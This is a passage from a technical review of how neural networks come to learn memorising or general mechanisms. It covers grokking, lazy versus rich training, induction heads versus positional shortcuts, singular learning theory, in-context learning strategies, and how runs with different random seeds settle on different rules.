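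This is a prediction, made before anyone had reported the behaviour, about which of two mechanisms a network ends up with. However, the critical size was measured rather than derived from the theory.

Near the critical size, the theory allows real networks either to mix the memorising and rule circuits or to settle on one. In the simulation, a circuit of strength s has weights of length proportional to s^(1/κ), where κ stands for the number of layers. Suppose memorising needs weights twice as long as the rule does for the same scores. If κ is 1, the combination with the shortest weights gets 80 percent of its strength from the rule and 20 percent from memorising. If κ is 2 or more, the shortest weights come from using the rule alone. In at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, accuracy rose late and only partway, including one run that reached 83 percent.

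The account does not explain why the general rule is slower to learn. It also relies on weight decay, although networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with small weights might have the same effect, but more slowly.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked while the norm of its weights increased, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink. They argue that the network starts in the lazy regime, where it fits the training data with its random initial features, and generalises only once it has learned better ones.

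Their main example has D random inputs and a target proportional to the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. Each neuron takes a weighted sum h and outputs h + (ε/2)h². When ε is small, the initial features are nearly linear, so they help little with learning a square. A lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalise, whereas a network that learns features needs only about D, up to logarithmic factors. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, that is about 10,000 examples compared with a few hundred. Between those amounts, the network can generalise only after its features change.

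To test this, Kumar and colleagues varied the multiplier on the network's output. Large multipliers, which make training lazier, lengthened the delay before the network generalised, and small ones removed it. Changing the multiplier also controlled grokking on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, even though that transformer was trained with AdamW and weight decay. In the main example, networks with worse initial features ended with a lower test loss because they had to replace those features.

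This explains why there is a delay but not why the jump is so sudden. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that it can be sharp when the initial weights are large and weight decay is small. They study smooth networks that are homogeneous, like those in Lyu and Li's margin theorem. If the weights start at scale α and the decay strength is λ, their overall size shrinks as

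α e^(−λt)

while their direction hardly changes. As long as the weights are large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, and training stays lazy. The weights reach ordinary size at about

t = (1/λ) ln α

With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, this wait is about 4,600 units of time. Doubling λ halves the wait, and squaring α doubles it. In the limit of very large α, the network is still at the lazy solution after 99 percent of the wait, but before 101 percent it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights or the largest margin.

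The solution a network reaches late in training can generalise worse than the early one. A diagonal linear network first reaches the solution with the largest margin for a given sum of squared coefficients, then typically switches to the one with the largest margin for a given sum of absolute values. This switch helps when few inputs matter. With 100,000 inputs, three of them relevant, and 256 examples, the network fitted the training data early and later jumped to 100 percent test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues then constructed data that suited the early solution. As they had predicted, the network first reached 100 percent test accuracy and later fell to about 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. They call this misgrokking. It shows that weight decay favours solutions with small weights, whether or not they generalise.

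Another of their examples is a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5 percent of its entries given. The lazy solution fits those entries and puts zero everywhere else. The network fitted the given entries in about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million.

In the modular addition experiments, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump to generalisation, in the direction the theory predicts. But those networks used ReLU neurons, which the theory's smoothness assumption excludes. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also analyses two phases, fast convergence to the lazy solution and then a slow drift towards the rich one.

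### How features emerge after memorisation

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, gives weight decay a different role. In the first of three stages, the output layer of a two-layer network fits the answers using random hidden features. The hidden layer learns only from the remaining error, and weight decay stops that error from vanishing. Suppose a single feature and its target both equal 1. With squared error and weight decay λ, the best output weight is 1/(1 + λ), which leaves an error of λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.0099 for λ = 0.01. Without decay, the error would shrink to zero and the hidden layer would stop learning.

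In the second stage, each hidden neuron independently climbs an energy function that measures how strongly its output correlates with the answers. For modular addition with squared neurons, every peak of this function is a single-frequency wave, much as in the derivations of the previous section. In the third stage, the neurons start to interact. Those with similar outputs push one another apart, and the gradient shifts towards frequencies the network still lacks.

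Tian also derives how much data the network needs as the modulus p grows. The peaks survive if the network trains on a random sample of p ln p of the p² pairs, up to a constant factor. The required share is therefore proportional to (ln p)/p, which falls by about 36 percent between p = 71 and p = 127. Experiments followed the predicted curve. With too few pairs, the peaks move, and neurons that climb them memorise instead of generalising. This could explain ungrokking, because training on a smaller set can remove the peak a neuron sits on.

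Near the boundary, both kinds of peak can exist, and the optimiser's settings can affect which one the network reaches. With p = 127 and 20 percent of the pairs, Adam found Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005. Comparing the two circuits' weights would not have predicted this difference.

He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, based on a network trained on 75 percent of the pairs for p = 23. In the memorising stage, the network's neurons already contain waves, but each neuron mixes several frequencies, and this imperfect Fourier solution fits only the training pairs. This differs from the picture of two separate circuits. In the second stage, the dominant frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. The third stage begins after about 10,000 steps, when weight decay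 becomes the main influence on training and test accuracy slowly approaches 100 percent.

Part of the rise in test accuracy has a simpler cause. The network applies the same weights to both numbers, so it always gives 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 the same answer. With 75 percent of the pairs in training, roughly 70 percent of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set, and memorising is enough to get those right. The network first learned the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs and on the test pairs fell to zero.

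### Weight decay and wrong labels

A little weight decay took Wang and colleagues' network from memorising to generalising, even though a tenth of the answers in its training data were wrong (see the opening section). Stronger decay produced two other outcomes.

| Weight decay | Correct training answers | Wrong training answers | Held-back pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Learned | Failed |
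| 0.0001 | Almost all learned | Almost all learned | Almost all right |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Dropped | Right |
| 0.001 | Training did not converge | Training did not converge | Training did not converge |

At 0.0001, the network learns the rule and also memorises about a thousand exceptions, so the two mechanisms can coexist. The efficiency account fits what happens at 0.0005. Memorising an exception takes extra weight and improves the answer to one example, whereas the rule improves the answers to thousands. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the neurons that grew despite the decay had nearly pure frequencies, and their growth was driven mostly by the correctly labelled pairs.

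The weight decay values that produce these different outcomes span a narrow range and apply only to this set-up. AdamW, which applies decay separately from the gradient, required about 1,000 times as much decay for similar results.

They also partly explain why memorising starts faster. Early in training, the loss fell faster on the wrongly labelled examples than on the correct ones. While the weights are small, fitting one example also helps fit any other that shares a number and an answer with it. Correct modular addition has no such pairs, because each first number gives each answer exactly once, but random answers create some by chance. If the training set included every pair of numbers, a wrongly labelled example would have about two such partners on average, and a correctly labelled one about 0.2.

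### Predicting the delay

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division under 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. For those, the number of steps roughly followed

T ∝ D^(−2.04) λ^(−0.64) η^(−0.50) H^(−0.27)

Here D is the share of pairs used for training, λ is the weight decay, η is the learning rate and H is the width. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times as fast, and doubling the width made it about 1.2 times as fast. The formula explains 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of T.

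These exponents do not match a delay caused only by shrinking weights. AdamW multiplies the weights by about 1 − ηλ at each step, so such a delay would be proportional to 1/(ηλ), with both exponents equal to −1. The formula probably fails near the critical dataset size, since Kataria used at least 30 percent of the pairs, and Varma and colleagues note that the delay rises extremely steeply as the dataset shrinks.

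Kataria also proposes that memorising is stable when weight decay is below about 1. Nearly all runs at or above that value generalised, compared with fewer than 60 percent at 0.1. But many runs below the proposed threshold also generalised, and others may have needed more than 150,000 steps to do so.

The evidence on the size of the weights is similarly mixed. In the 14 runs where Kataria tracked the weights through a clear delay between memorising and generalising, their length fell to a median of 42 percent of its value at memorisation. The weights grew in Kumar and colleagues' network, and in He and colleagues' they were still growing when the test loss began to fall. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation remains unclear.

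*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tries to predict the model size at which grokking begins. It separately measures how long models of different sizes take to memorise and to generalise. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, but consistently differed from it.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the word "grokking" may cover several different phenomena, so there may be no single explanation. It describes a linear network whose training data were too noisy to memorise. The gap between the network's training and test errors still closed late and abruptly, when it escaped from a solution with one mode to one with two.

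### A copying task with a shortcut

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) calculates when a network learns a general rule for copying and when it learns a shortcut instead.

Each training sequence consists of ℓ random filler tokens, a trigger token, an answer token, another ℓ filler tokens and the same trigger again. The network must then output the answer. With ℓ = 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at 5 and the second trigger at 9. Two mechanisms solve the task:

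- A positional shortcut uses the fact that the answer is always halfway along. If the second trigger is at position T, the shortcut copies the token at position (T + 1)/2.
- An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it.

The induction head and the shortcut both give the right answer on every training sequence, but their outputs differ when the two stretches of filler have unequal lengths. With one filler token before the first trigger and five after the answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. The induction head copies the answer, while the shortcut copies a filler token from position 5.

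The network has a single attention layer, whose input for each token includes the token itself, its position and the previous token. All trainable weights start at zero. Training takes one large gradient step on the matrix that turns attended tokens into predictions, and then one on the matrix W that determines attention. With one value of ℓ and one possible trigger, the score that the second trigger gives to an earlier token is roughly proportional to

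(1/T)[the token is at position ℓ + 2 or ℓ + 3] + (1/T)[the previous token was the trigger]

where each bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. This leaves out terms that mix positions with tokens. The first bracket is the shortcut and the second is the induction head, so one gradient step produces both mechanisms at once. Their relative strength then determines which token receives the most attention.

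Varying ℓ weakens the shortcut. If a length ℓ occurs with probability q(ℓ), it strengthens only its own positional rule, by about q(ℓ)/ℓ apart from a constant, since T is roughly 2ℓ. But every length strengthens the same induction head. Kawata and colleagues therefore compare the largest contribution with the total:

R = max q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ

They call R the max-sum ratio. If ℓ is always 3, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, then

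R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.27

More possible triggers weaken the induction head, because the network must learn to match each trigger separately. With N triggers, each match gets 1/N of the signal, whereas the positional rules work for every trigger. In the simplified calculation with two triggers, the shortcut is twice as strong as the induction head when ℓ is always 3. When ℓ ranges from 3 to 8, the induction head is about 1.8 times as strong as the strongest positional rule. When Kawata and colleagues trained the network in these two cases, the attention matrices showed the same reversal.

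The threshold for R is provably of order 1/N. When R is below one constant multiple of 1/N, the trained network copies correctly for every combination of filler lengths that fits within its maximum input length. When R is above a larger multiple, the network fails on some of these combinations. The theorem does not give the two constants or cover values of R between the two multiples. A similar result holds for large enough finite training sets.

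Because each length counts in proportion to 1/ℓ, longer sequences help more than a wider range of lengths. Suppose there are ten triggers, the threshold is exactly 1/10, and all lengths in the training data are equally likely. If the lengths start at 1, the data would have to include every length up to 12,367 to reach the threshold. If they start at 10, lengths up to 26 would be enough.

Longer sequences also take more compute to process, roughly in proportion to ℓ². Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the mixture of lengths that needs the least compute while keeping R no higher than 1/N. That mixture uses only the lengths from 1 to N, with probabilities proportional to length. For three triggers, the probabilities are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Dividing each by its length gives 1/6, so R is (1/6)/(3/6) = 1/3, exactly the limit. The average of ℓ² is 6. If lengths starting at 1 were equally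 likely, they would have to go up to 11 to meet the same limit, and the average of ℓ² would be 46.

### Tests of the copying theory

Kawata and colleagues first trained the one-layer network with the two-step procedure on ranges of ℓ between 3 and 15. Accuracy on sequences with unequal stretches rose as they raised the top of the range, and a wider range was needed when there were more triggers. The network also made the errors the theory predicts, often copying the token halfway along or the token at the earliest position where an answer had occurred in training. Both errors became rarer as the range widened.

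They then trained a three-layer transformer in the ordinary way, using AdamW to update all its weights together, with ranges of ℓ that extended up to 40. More varied lengths again improved copying on unequal stretches and reduced the positional errors, but the transition was less sharp. The task had only one possible trigger, so this experiment could not test how the threshold depends on the number of triggers.

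The result meets most of the conditions for a fair prediction. It starts from the data and the training rule, the rival mechanism fits the training data perfectly, and unequal stretches distinguish the two mechanisms. It also follows the training steps, whereas Cui and colleagues' earlier model of positional and semantic attention compared the minima of the loss. But the theory drastically simplifies training to two large steps from zero. The input also includes the previous token, which a transformer normally has to retrieve with an earlier attention layer before an induction head can work. The theory therefore assumes part of the general mechanism, and Kawata and colleagues leave open what happens when a network must learn both layers together.

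## Can the choice be predicted without following the training path?

Most of the theories so far predict a network's mechanism by following its weights through training. A rival view holds that the path hardly matters. If one solution occupies far more of weight space than the others that fit the data, almost any search method is likely to find it. A theorist could then predict the outcome by comparing how much of weight space each solution occupies.

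These sizes can differ enormously, because some solutions leave many weights free. Suppose a network has 100 hidden neurons and one solution needs only three of them. If the output weights of the other 97 are close to zero, their input weights can take almost any values with little effect on the network's answers. A solution that needs all 100 neurons doesn't leave those input weights free.

### Random weights that fit the data

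Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this view in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual noisy kind). They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, stopping each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible lists of answers as a different function.

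They did this a million times. For comparison, they estimated how often each function would appear if they drew the weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training images. Sampling this way is infeasible for 10,000 images, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, which is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the outcomes under both gradient descent and random sampling. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 percent for gradient descent and 1.61 percent for random sampling. Adam and several other optimisers gave similar results, as did other architectures and data sets. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture accounts for most of the preference for good solutions, and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments.

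However, two networks that agree on 100 ordinary test images may still use different mechanisms. Mingard and colleagues also found that the probability of getting several images wrong together was close to the product of the probabilities of getting each one wrong. Much of the agreement may therefore mean only that the same images are hard for both methods.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues avoided the approximation in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network got every training example right. This works only for tiny training sets. If each random network had an independent 50% chance of getting each image right, fitting 32 images would take about four billion tries on average.

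Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 images from two classes and a convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. Some settings of those weights fit the training images but get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet guessing weights at random produced networks about as accurate as those from gradient descent. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones. They compared networks with similar losses after rescaling the weights, and they acknowledge that gradient descent does much better when the losses aren't matched.

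In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guessing gave an average test accuracy of 82.8 percent. Gradient descent gave 83.6 percent when its initial weights came from the same wide range as the guesses, but 96.3 percent with a standard initialisation. The large initial weights produced large outputs, so the loss became tiny as soon as the network got every training image right. The gradient then almost vanished, which in effect stopped training early. Guessing does not have this problem, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks leaves their answers unchanged.

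Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guessing. These networks already fit the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So in this experiment, the best solutions occupied only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

To separate the optimiser's effect from the architecture's, they varied the network's width and depth. Gradient descent did better with greater width, but guessing barely changed, so they attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Greater depth made guessing worse and gradient descent either worse or no better, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that guessing also improves with width, but their result depended on how they rescaled the loss.

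These effects of size may not hold in general. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, where the product of several trained matrices must match partial information about a target matrix. It proves that guessing gets worse with width but better with depth.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give the volume hypothesis some theoretical support. They choose weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit n examples in a ReLU network of width W and depth D. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the right function, the probability of a wrong answer on a new input is at most about

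wdWD/n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 2, the numerator is 100,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The proof uses the fact that a small network fits inside a large one in a vast number of ways, which also explains the saddles in staged learning. A similar bound holds when some training labels are wrong. But nobody can train a network this way, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent behaves like random choice.

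In at least one case, assuming that learning algorithms choose among all solutions at random would predict the wrong kind of solution. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) discusses the binary perceptron, a single neuron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The great majority of its solutions are isolated from one another, and algorithms have difficulty finding them. The solutions algorithms do find are much rarer but have many others nearby.

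### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures the room around a solution more precisely. It assigns every setting of the weights a probability, called the posterior. After n examples, the posterior of weights with average loss L is proportional to e^(−nL) times their probability before any data.

The total for one solution also depends on how many nearby weight settings are almost as good. The learning coefficient λ measures this. Each time we halve the amount by which the loss may exceed its minimum, the volume of weights within that limit shrinks by a factor of 2^λ. For one weight w and the loss w², halving the limit shrinks the permitted range by a factor of √2, so λ = ½. The loss w⁴ is flatter near zero and has λ = ¼. With d weights, λ = d/2 if the loss grows quadratically in every direction, and each weight that doesn't affect the loss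 lowers λ by ½.

Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much to the total. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so the solution's share of the posterior is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The solution with the lowest free energy has the largest share. Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.02 and λ = 10, and a complex one has loss 0 and λ = 50.

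| Examples, n | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89.1 | 345.4 |
| 10,000 | 292.1 | 460.5 |
| 19,800 | 494.9 | 494.7 |
| 30,000 | 703.1 | 515.4 |

The two are equal when 0.02n = 40 ln n, at n of about 19,800. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference. The odds favor the simple solution by about a million to one at 19,000 examples, and the complex one by about three billion to one at 21,000. If both solutions had the same loss, the one with the lower λ would be favored at every n.

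*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to calculate λ exactly. The network receives six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, and must reconstruct them after passing them through two hidden neurons. The network assigns each input a direction in a plane, and at many points where the gradient is zero, these directions form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

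The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher by 1.5 because it fixes three more numbers, two for the sixth direction and one for that input's bias. With only the two terms above, the switch would come at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also include a constant for each polygon, and they predict a switch at about 600. When they sampled weights from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700.

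When Chen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon, they never saw a change from pentagon to hexagon. They suggest that this change might happen but is very unlikely at any one step. The runs did pause at polygons that the theory had identified, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell from one plateau to the next. The formula therefore predicted the direction of training better than its end point. Chen and colleagues propose that every change between plateaus during training has a counterpart in the posterior, but that not every change in the posterior need have one in training. They could not determine whether two of the changes they observed had counterparts.

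Later work tries to connect the learning coefficient λ with how the weights move during training. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) calculates how long noisy gradient descent stays near one solution before it crosses a barrier to another. This time depends on λ even when the barrier's height is fixed. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that noise moves the weights towards solutions with more free directions, but its theory excludes functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives λ for the lazy and feature-learning solutions of small quadratic networks, and treats grokking as a switch between them.

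### Steering a network between two bracket rules

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the learning coefficient to change which algorithm a network learns. They trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets was properly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of bracket. The omitted sequences distinguish the two rules, because only a counting network accepts them.

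Wang and Murfet took trained networks of both kinds and measured how giving more weight to each training example would change λ. Sequences that are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "()))", raised λ for the nesting networks, so they predicted that adding more of these sequences would make networks learn to count. They also chose sequences with almost equal numbers of the two brackets, which they expected to raise λ for the counting networks and so favour nesting. They then trained 100 new networks on each data set.

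| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more almost-nested sequences | 0.4% |
| With more almost-equal sequences | 49.7% |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and with the almost-nested sequences all 100 networks learned to count. But the almost-equal sequences worked for a different reason than intended. They lowered λ for both kinds of network, but more for the nesting ones.

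This is a demanding test, since both rules fit the training data and the measurement uses inputs outside it. But it cannot show that volume caused the result, because new examples also change the gradients from the first step. The results on the original data are also hard to explain by volume alone. Some networks learned to count and others learned nesting, depending partly on their random start, but with equal losses the formula would give almost all the probability to one rule unless the two values of λ were very close.

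Wang and Murfet also applied the method to a small language model with three million parameters. Ignoring the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving those tokens two or four times their normal weight made the heads form sooner.

### Memorised tasks or a general method

Regression in context, where a network must work out a linear rule from the examples in its input, offers a larger test. Suppose that every training sequence for a transformer uses one of D fixed rules, which the researchers drew at random before training. The network could then learn either of two strategies:

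- A memorising predictor compares the examples with the D rules from training and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the rules that fit better.
- A general predictor allows for any rule that the researchers could have drawn. For linear rules with normally distributed coefficients, this is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero.

If the only training rules were y = x and y = 4x, the memorising predictor and ridge regression would disagree on a new sequence that follows y = 2x. Suppose the coefficients and the noise both have variance 1, and the network has seen ten examples with x = 1 and an average y of 2. For another x = 1, the memorising predictor would answer almost exactly 1, while ridge regression would answer 1.82.

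In 2023, Allan Raventós and others found that the choice depends on D. Transformers trained on few rules memorised them, while those trained on enough rules learned the general method. For intermediate values of D, a network can learn the general method first and lose it later, which researchers call transience. Other tasks have more than two candidate strategies. In 2024, Core Francisco Park and others identified four in transformers trained on Markov chains, where each symbol depends on the one before. The network either retrieves a chain seen in training or infers a new one, using the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs of symbols.

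Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict how the balance between memorising and generalising changes during training. They model the network's output as a mixture:

output = P × (memorising prediction) + (1 − P) × (general prediction)

P = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs, and raise the file size to a power β before taking the difference. A longer list of tasks makes a larger file, so ΔK grows with D.

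Early in training the complexity term dominates, and the network behaves like the simpler, general predictor. The first term grows with N and eventually favours memorising. The free-energy formula has a similar trade-off, but it measures complexity by how much room a solution has in weight space, and its complexity term grows with ln n.

They tested the model on regression, on a classification task adapted from Nguyen and Reddy, and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a sample. For each setting they fitted only α, β and γ to the transformer's outputs at some values of N and D, then predicted its outputs at others. Across 72 comparisons with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions, the average R² was 0.97 for regression (1 is a perfect prediction), the average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urn task.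 The calculated P also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the outputs were to the memorising predictor, a measure they had not used for fitting.

Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorising overtakes the general method:

N* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Suppose α = 0.5 and an increase in the number of tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL. The fraction becomes four times as large, and N* becomes 16 times as large. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that this time would grow faster than the number of tasks, and experiments confirmed it, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve. They also found that networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, whereas Raventós and others had reported that such networks only came closer to the general method. The apparent threshold may therefore depend partly on how long researchers train the networks. If the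 two predictors give nearly the same outputs, ΔL is close to zero and the network could keep using the general method indefinitely.

The accuracy is impressive, but the model does not predict the choice from the data and architecture alone. Its three parameters are fitted to the transformer's behaviour, and earlier research had already identified the two strategies. Wider networks memorised more, but the model did not predict this and matches it only with a smaller fitted β. The accuracy figures also cover only sequences from the training tasks, so they do not test the model's predictions for new tasks.

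Liam Carroll and others applied singular learning theory to the same regression problem in 2025 and derived a similar trade-off. They could test it only qualitatively, because they had no direct way to estimate the complexity of the two ideal predictors.

### What the path adds

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that transient generalisation is a stage of incomplete memorising, rather than the result of competition between two finished solutions. On this account, the network moves towards the memorising solution throughout training, but it learns the low-degree parts first, and those parts happen to approximate the general method. The theory describes a model with fixed features, but transformers also learned the truncated solution it predicts.

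*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) obtains the effect of task diversity by following gradient flow in a simplified model. The training loss fell steadily with both 10 and 100 tasks, but the test loss rose with 10 tasks and fell with 100.

The strategies can also influence each other while they develop. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) used a task that a transformer could solve either from its context or from associations stored in its weights. The transformer first learned from context, then moved to a combination of the two. The early and later strategies shared parts of their circuits, and they competed but also helped each other develop. A formula that compares only the fit and complexity of finished solutions does not account for this help.

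*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) changed how fast networks learned Markov chains. One change to training sped up memorising when there were few chains, but did not affect how fast networks learned the general method when there were many. Another delayed the general method without affecting memorising. This suggests that networks learn two mechanisms, each at its own speed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they gradually complete a single solution, although the tasks differ.

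Networks in the same experiments also memorised only some of the chains when there were more than about 256. Extrapolation suggests that with more than about 5,000 chains they would memorise none, however long they trained. Wurgaft and colleagues' mixture gives every task the same P, so it does not describe a network that has memorised only part of its training set.

The two kinds of account are hard to separate when every training step uses new examples, because the amount of data and the distance along the training path then increase together. The accounts make different predictions when only one of these changes, or when the initial weights change.

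| Situation | Volume or Bayesian account | Path-based account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different initialisation scale, same data | Little change | The solution can change | Accuracy rose from 83.6 to 96.3 percent (Peleg and Hein) |
| More training on a fixed data set | The network ends at the solution the posterior favours | The network can get stuck elsewhere | No change from pentagon to hexagon (Chen and colleagues) |
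| Different random starts, same data | Nearly all runs agree, unless the free energies are close | Runs can split between solutions | Some networks counted brackets and others checked nesting (Wang and Murfet) |
| Known initial weights | No better prediction for that run | A better prediction for that run | For addition with p = 7, equations started from the real initial weights predicted most neurons' frequencies |

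The path-based account does better in all four rows, but these rows cover small networks that researchers could track during training or retrain many times. No path-based theory has yet predicted outputs throughout training with comparable accuracy for the transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues studied.

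## Do the predictions survive a change of random seed or optimiser?

Most of the theory so far describes gradient flow from small weights, where the starting weights fully determine the outcome. Real training also depends on the order of the examples, the step size and how the optimiser rescales each step. A random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples.

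### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the network had to give the current order of the objects. Li and colleagues considered four possible algorithms, including working through the sequence one step at a time, but found signs of only two:

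- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Each layer doubles the length covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements.
- The parity-associative algorithm starts with the parity, which is whether the objects have undergone an even or odd number of swaps in total. For three objects, this leaves three of the six possible orders. The network then finds the right one by a similar process of doubling.

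Both kinds of network were almost perfect on sequences of the training length, so the researchers used other tests to tell them apart. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original internal signals for part of the sequence at one layer. In associative networks, the part they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth. In parity networks, restoring signals in the middle layers sometimes recovered everything about the original answer except its parity. Simple classifiers could also detect the parity from the early layers of parity networks, but in associative networks only from the last layer or not at all.

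The two kinds of network also failed differently on longer sequences. Parity networks still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full order wrong. Associative networks started getting both wrong at the same length, which was usually longer. Li and colleagues caution that a network could pass all these tests and still use a more complicated mechanism.

Networks that started from the same pretrained weights could end up with either mechanism when only the order of the training data differed. Gradient flow on the average loss doesn't depend on data order, so it would give all these runs the same outcome. In the sparse-parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, by contrast, the starting weights mattered more than the examples. How well we can predict the outcome from the starting weights therefore depends on the task.

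How likely a network was to learn each mechanism depended on its architecture and pretraining, but hardly on its size. Networks with the GPT-2 architecture split roughly evenly between the associative and parity algorithms. Networks with the Pythia architecture mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity algorithm if they started from random weights.

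Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned by first training it on something else. Networks first trained to predict only the parity learned the parity algorithm, even when they were pretrained Pythia networks. Networks first trained on artificial documents in which certain rearrangements tended to occur together always learned the associative algorithm. Documents of uniformly random rearrangements made no difference. If mechanisms compete during training, early training on parity should help the parity algorithm, but the effect of the documents with co-occurring rearrangements is harder to explain.

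### Runs that settle on different rules

A similar choice arises between rules of grammar. To turn "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, English moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, giving "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on the sentence's structure. A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary would give "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" For many simpler sentences, both rules give the same question.

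In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers only on questions that fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear one, using 50 seeds for each data set. Every run learned the training task perfectly. On sentences that separated the rules, the runs whose accuracy had stabilised scored either about 100 percent, following the hierarchical rule, or about 0 percent, following the linear one. Other runs swung between high and low accuracy during training, so their results depended on when training stopped.

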